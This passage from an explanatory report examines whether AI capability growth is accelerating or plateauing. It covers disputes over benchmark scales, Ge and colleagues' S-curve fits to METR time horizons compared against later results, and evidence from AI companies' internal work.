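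Lewis's larger objection concerns the choice of benchmarks. People design tests to separate current models from one another, so the tests change as the models do. If progress in capability slowed while each new test covered a narrower range of ability than the last, small gains in capability would produce large gains in scores, and progress could look steady. The slopes in Ho and colleagues' formula can correct for this, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

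He applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. When he ran the index's code, benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or twice as steep without the penalty. The break in the trend could therefore come partly from the benchmarks. He argues that METR's time horizons also join easier tasks to harder ones, so they don't independently confirm the acceleration.

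Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests may really have steeper slopes, in which case the fit already corrects for them. The absence of acceleration on WeirdML is consistent with both his account and Epoch AI's. One commenter replied that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. One could test his account directly by refitting the index with several link functions, and with different ones for different benchmarks, to see whether the break remains.

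Comparing developers gives some evidence that the acceleration is not merely a distortion of the scale. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the scale were simply stretched above a certain score, every developer's progress should appear to speed up at that score. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic passed that score in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 139, well before its own progress sped up. However, the data for single developers are sparse, and a set of tests that favours reasoning could still exaggerate each developer's gains at the time it adopted the new training.

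Even a perfect scale of benchmark performance might not measure useful ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short period, but this kind of evidence could reveal slower progress in practical work while the index continued to climb.

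Lewis's argument applies much less to the order of models than to the distances between them. If a newer model clearly outperforms an older one across many tests, no respacing of the scale can make them equal, so the rise from 130 to 174 is strong evidence that the abilities these benchmarks test have not stopped improving. Claims about speed are weaker, because compressing the upper part of the scale enough would turn the acceleration of 2024 into steady growth or even a slowdown. The same problem affects Ge, Bastani and Bastani's claim that capability has passed its inflection point, since the position of an inflection point also depends on the scale.

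## S-curves fitted to time horizons: a forecast plateau compared with later results

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that AI capability has passed its inflection point. Unlike most arguments for a slowdown, theirs includes dates, so it can be checked against later results.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier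 AI Models* explains. In the notation of Ge and colleagues,

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic formula from the first section, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from human working times, whereas Ho and colleagues have to infer it from the models' scores.

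GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and the model usually works on them for much less time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon h has no upper limit. If log h rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

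METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit for this trend because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve barely constrains its maximum. Far below the inflection point, a curve with maximum γ is practically the exponential γeˣ. Doubling γ and shifting the curve slightly later leaves the early values almost unchanged, so the same data can fit a maximum of ten hours or a thousand.

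### The forecast plateau

Ge and colleagues nevertheless found an inflection point, on 6 June 2025, when they fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the June date with a horizon of 137 minutes, and the curve passes close to the recent models, so its maximum can't be much more than four and a half hours.

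Their second model is meant to explain why growth had looked exponential for so long. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two components, the abilities of the base model and the boost from training it to reason:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points on 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, developers first improved base models by adding data and making the models larger, until this became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows as each component matures, and levels off after the last one. Further exponential growth would need a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

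### Why the fitting errors settle little

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error on the time horizons. None of the AI models had a horizon of more than a few hours, so the mean squared errors must be in squared minutes, and their square roots give the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
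| Base × reasoning, S-curves | Success on tasks | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, splines | Success on tasks | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | Success on tasks | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve's squared error in minutes is about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimise it. This measure depends almost entirely on the last few models. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the total, while predicting 274 minutes for GPT-5, twice its horizon, adds almost 19,000. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so both errors count equally.

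The last row of the table shows that the comparison means little. A single exponential is a special case of a product of two exponentials, with the reasoning term set to zero. If both fits had minimised squared error, the more flexible curve could not have had a larger error than METR's, but its error is more than eight times as large.

All these errors are also measured on the same data used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. The apparent bend depends on eight models released over fourteen months.

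Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, and say the multiplicative assumption needs much more validation. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible and present their model as an alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal. They ask others to compare the forecasts with new data as they arrive.

### The forecast against later models

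When the paper appeared on 4 February 2026, one published measurement was already slightly above the single S-curve's maximum. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page the previous December, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, aims to explain that figure. One uncertain measurement would not have been enough to reject the curve, however.

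Later in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. METR now estimates its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is above the forecast maximum. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but the revision is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

METR's seven-month trend was also too low. At that pace, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to only about four hours by February 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that METR's revised estimates imply much faster growth since 2024.

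Forecasters who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but she abandoned that forecast as too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. One of her reasons was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though it solved only four reliably.

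In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with much longer tasks. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Together with Opus 4.6's result, this rules out a plateau at the level and date the single S-curve predicted.

The second model is harder to judge. Its projections stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, so they were also too low by February. After the reasoning inflection in June, better reasoning could at most double the horizon, and the base component had less than a doubling left. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have grown 2.9-fold between 6 June and 20 November, which is most of the growth the model still allowed. But METR's doubling time describes a longer trend, and growth just after an inflection point is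 still fast. Measurements from 2027 will test this model better.

The later results don't refute the broader claim that exponential growth depends on breakthroughs. In the theorem, a fixed set of technologies can never make percentage growth accelerate, because each S-curve's percentage growth only falls. The acceleration since 2024 therefore required something new, and reasoning is an obvious candidate. But the claim is hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any further growth to another breakthrough unless they say in advance what counts as one.

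The LessWrong post gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It predicts that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fifty-fold by shifting resources. Once the share is 50%, almost all further growth has to come from an increase in total computing power. Progress would then slow rather than stop, and the results up to November 2026 don't yet show a slowdown.

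### Whether every exponential becomes an S-curve

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses a forecast by Ge and colleagues, which he calls the Wharton forecast, to criticize the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He accepts that no process can grow forever, and that airspeed records did level off once each kind of engine had reached its limits. But he objects that nobody can tell from the slogan when growth will level off. For example, official forecasters predicted year after year that growth in solar power was about to level off, but it continued each time.

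Alexander is somewhat unfair to Ge and colleagues, who offered a competing hypothesis, not a firm prediction. He also picks his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. But the examples support his main point that a general belief in eventual limits gives no reason to expect a limit now.

He says the best way to predict a change in a trend is to understand what drives it, such as the construction of data centres and the pace of algorithmic progress. For someone who knows nothing about these drivers, he recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of T/(t + T) of ending within the next T years. If the AI trend is dated from 2019, t is 7 and the chance that it ends within two years is 22%.

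The rule's estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. Counting from then gives t = 2 and a 50% chance that the present pace ends within two years, although growth could then speed up rather than slow down. The rule is therefore a reasonable objection to confident forecasts of an imminent plateau, but it provides little support for expecting the current pace to last until 2030.

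### Time horizons also run out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can estimate it well only if its tasks are hard enough. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says METR must still build much longer tasks.

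This was enough only briefly. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the pace METR reported in November. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As a benchmark saturates, a time horizon becomes imprecise rather than flattening as a percentage score would, because few or no tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail.

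The human times at the top of the range are also uncertain. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured times, and the rest rely on estimates, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. Whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks remains untested. If it did, it would have understated how long those tasks take, which could also change the doubling time.

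Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve where METR had assumed a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost in a straight line outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

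The correction mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era. All the methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They mainly warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the present limit. Horizons would jump with little gain in ability if difficulty rose only slowly with length, and could stall while ability kept rising if difficulty rose steeply. The choice of tasks could therefore produce an S-curve in time horizons, much as Lewis argues for scales built from many benchmarks.

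METR's November update extends the range, but it relies on estimates of how long the new tasks would take people. The update is good evidence that models can now do harder tasks than before. The doubling time of 3.6 months is less certain because it also depends on those estimates.

### Work that requires judgement

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and little outside context, and a program can score the result. METR rates their "messiness" at an average of 3.2 out of 16. Epoch AI warns that progress may be slower where a computer can't easily check the answers, and that warning therefore applies here too.

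The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR described them a little more mildly, using the phrase "borderline-useful". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

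These results show that the abilities measured by the time horizon extend unevenly to research. They can't show a plateau, because a single round of tests measures performance at only one point in time. If later models do no better on the same tasks, that would be evidence of a limit in an area that is hard to score automatically.

### Work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google comes closer to measuring ordinary work. He uses 80% horizons, which are shorter than 50% horizons because a model must succeed four times out of five. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from the ECI differ from Google's data by a factor of 41 and from OpenAI's by a factor of 33. Naam also extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons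 of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but its size depends on which models Naam compares. Using the best available model instead of the same model makes the ratio for OpenAI four times as large. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the point at which METR called its earlier measurements unreliable.

An 80% horizon can also hit a ceiling. If more than a fifth of a company's requests are impossible as written, perhaps because they omit necessary information, even a perfect model could not reach 80% success at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Inconsistency also matters, because models often fail tasks they can complete on other attempts, and Humanity's First Exam found this for much easier tasks.

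OpenAI's account is more favourable than a 12-minute horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, says that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says that agents are succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks, but that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures improve. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because a system can complete some multi-day tasks with guidance and still fail more than a fifth of short, messy requests. The November report that Naam relies on, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also describes the agents' performance as uneven.

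METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress at the company has sped up. Mowshowitz, summarising it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, that contribution could be the kind of new component that Ge and colleagues say continued growth requires. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
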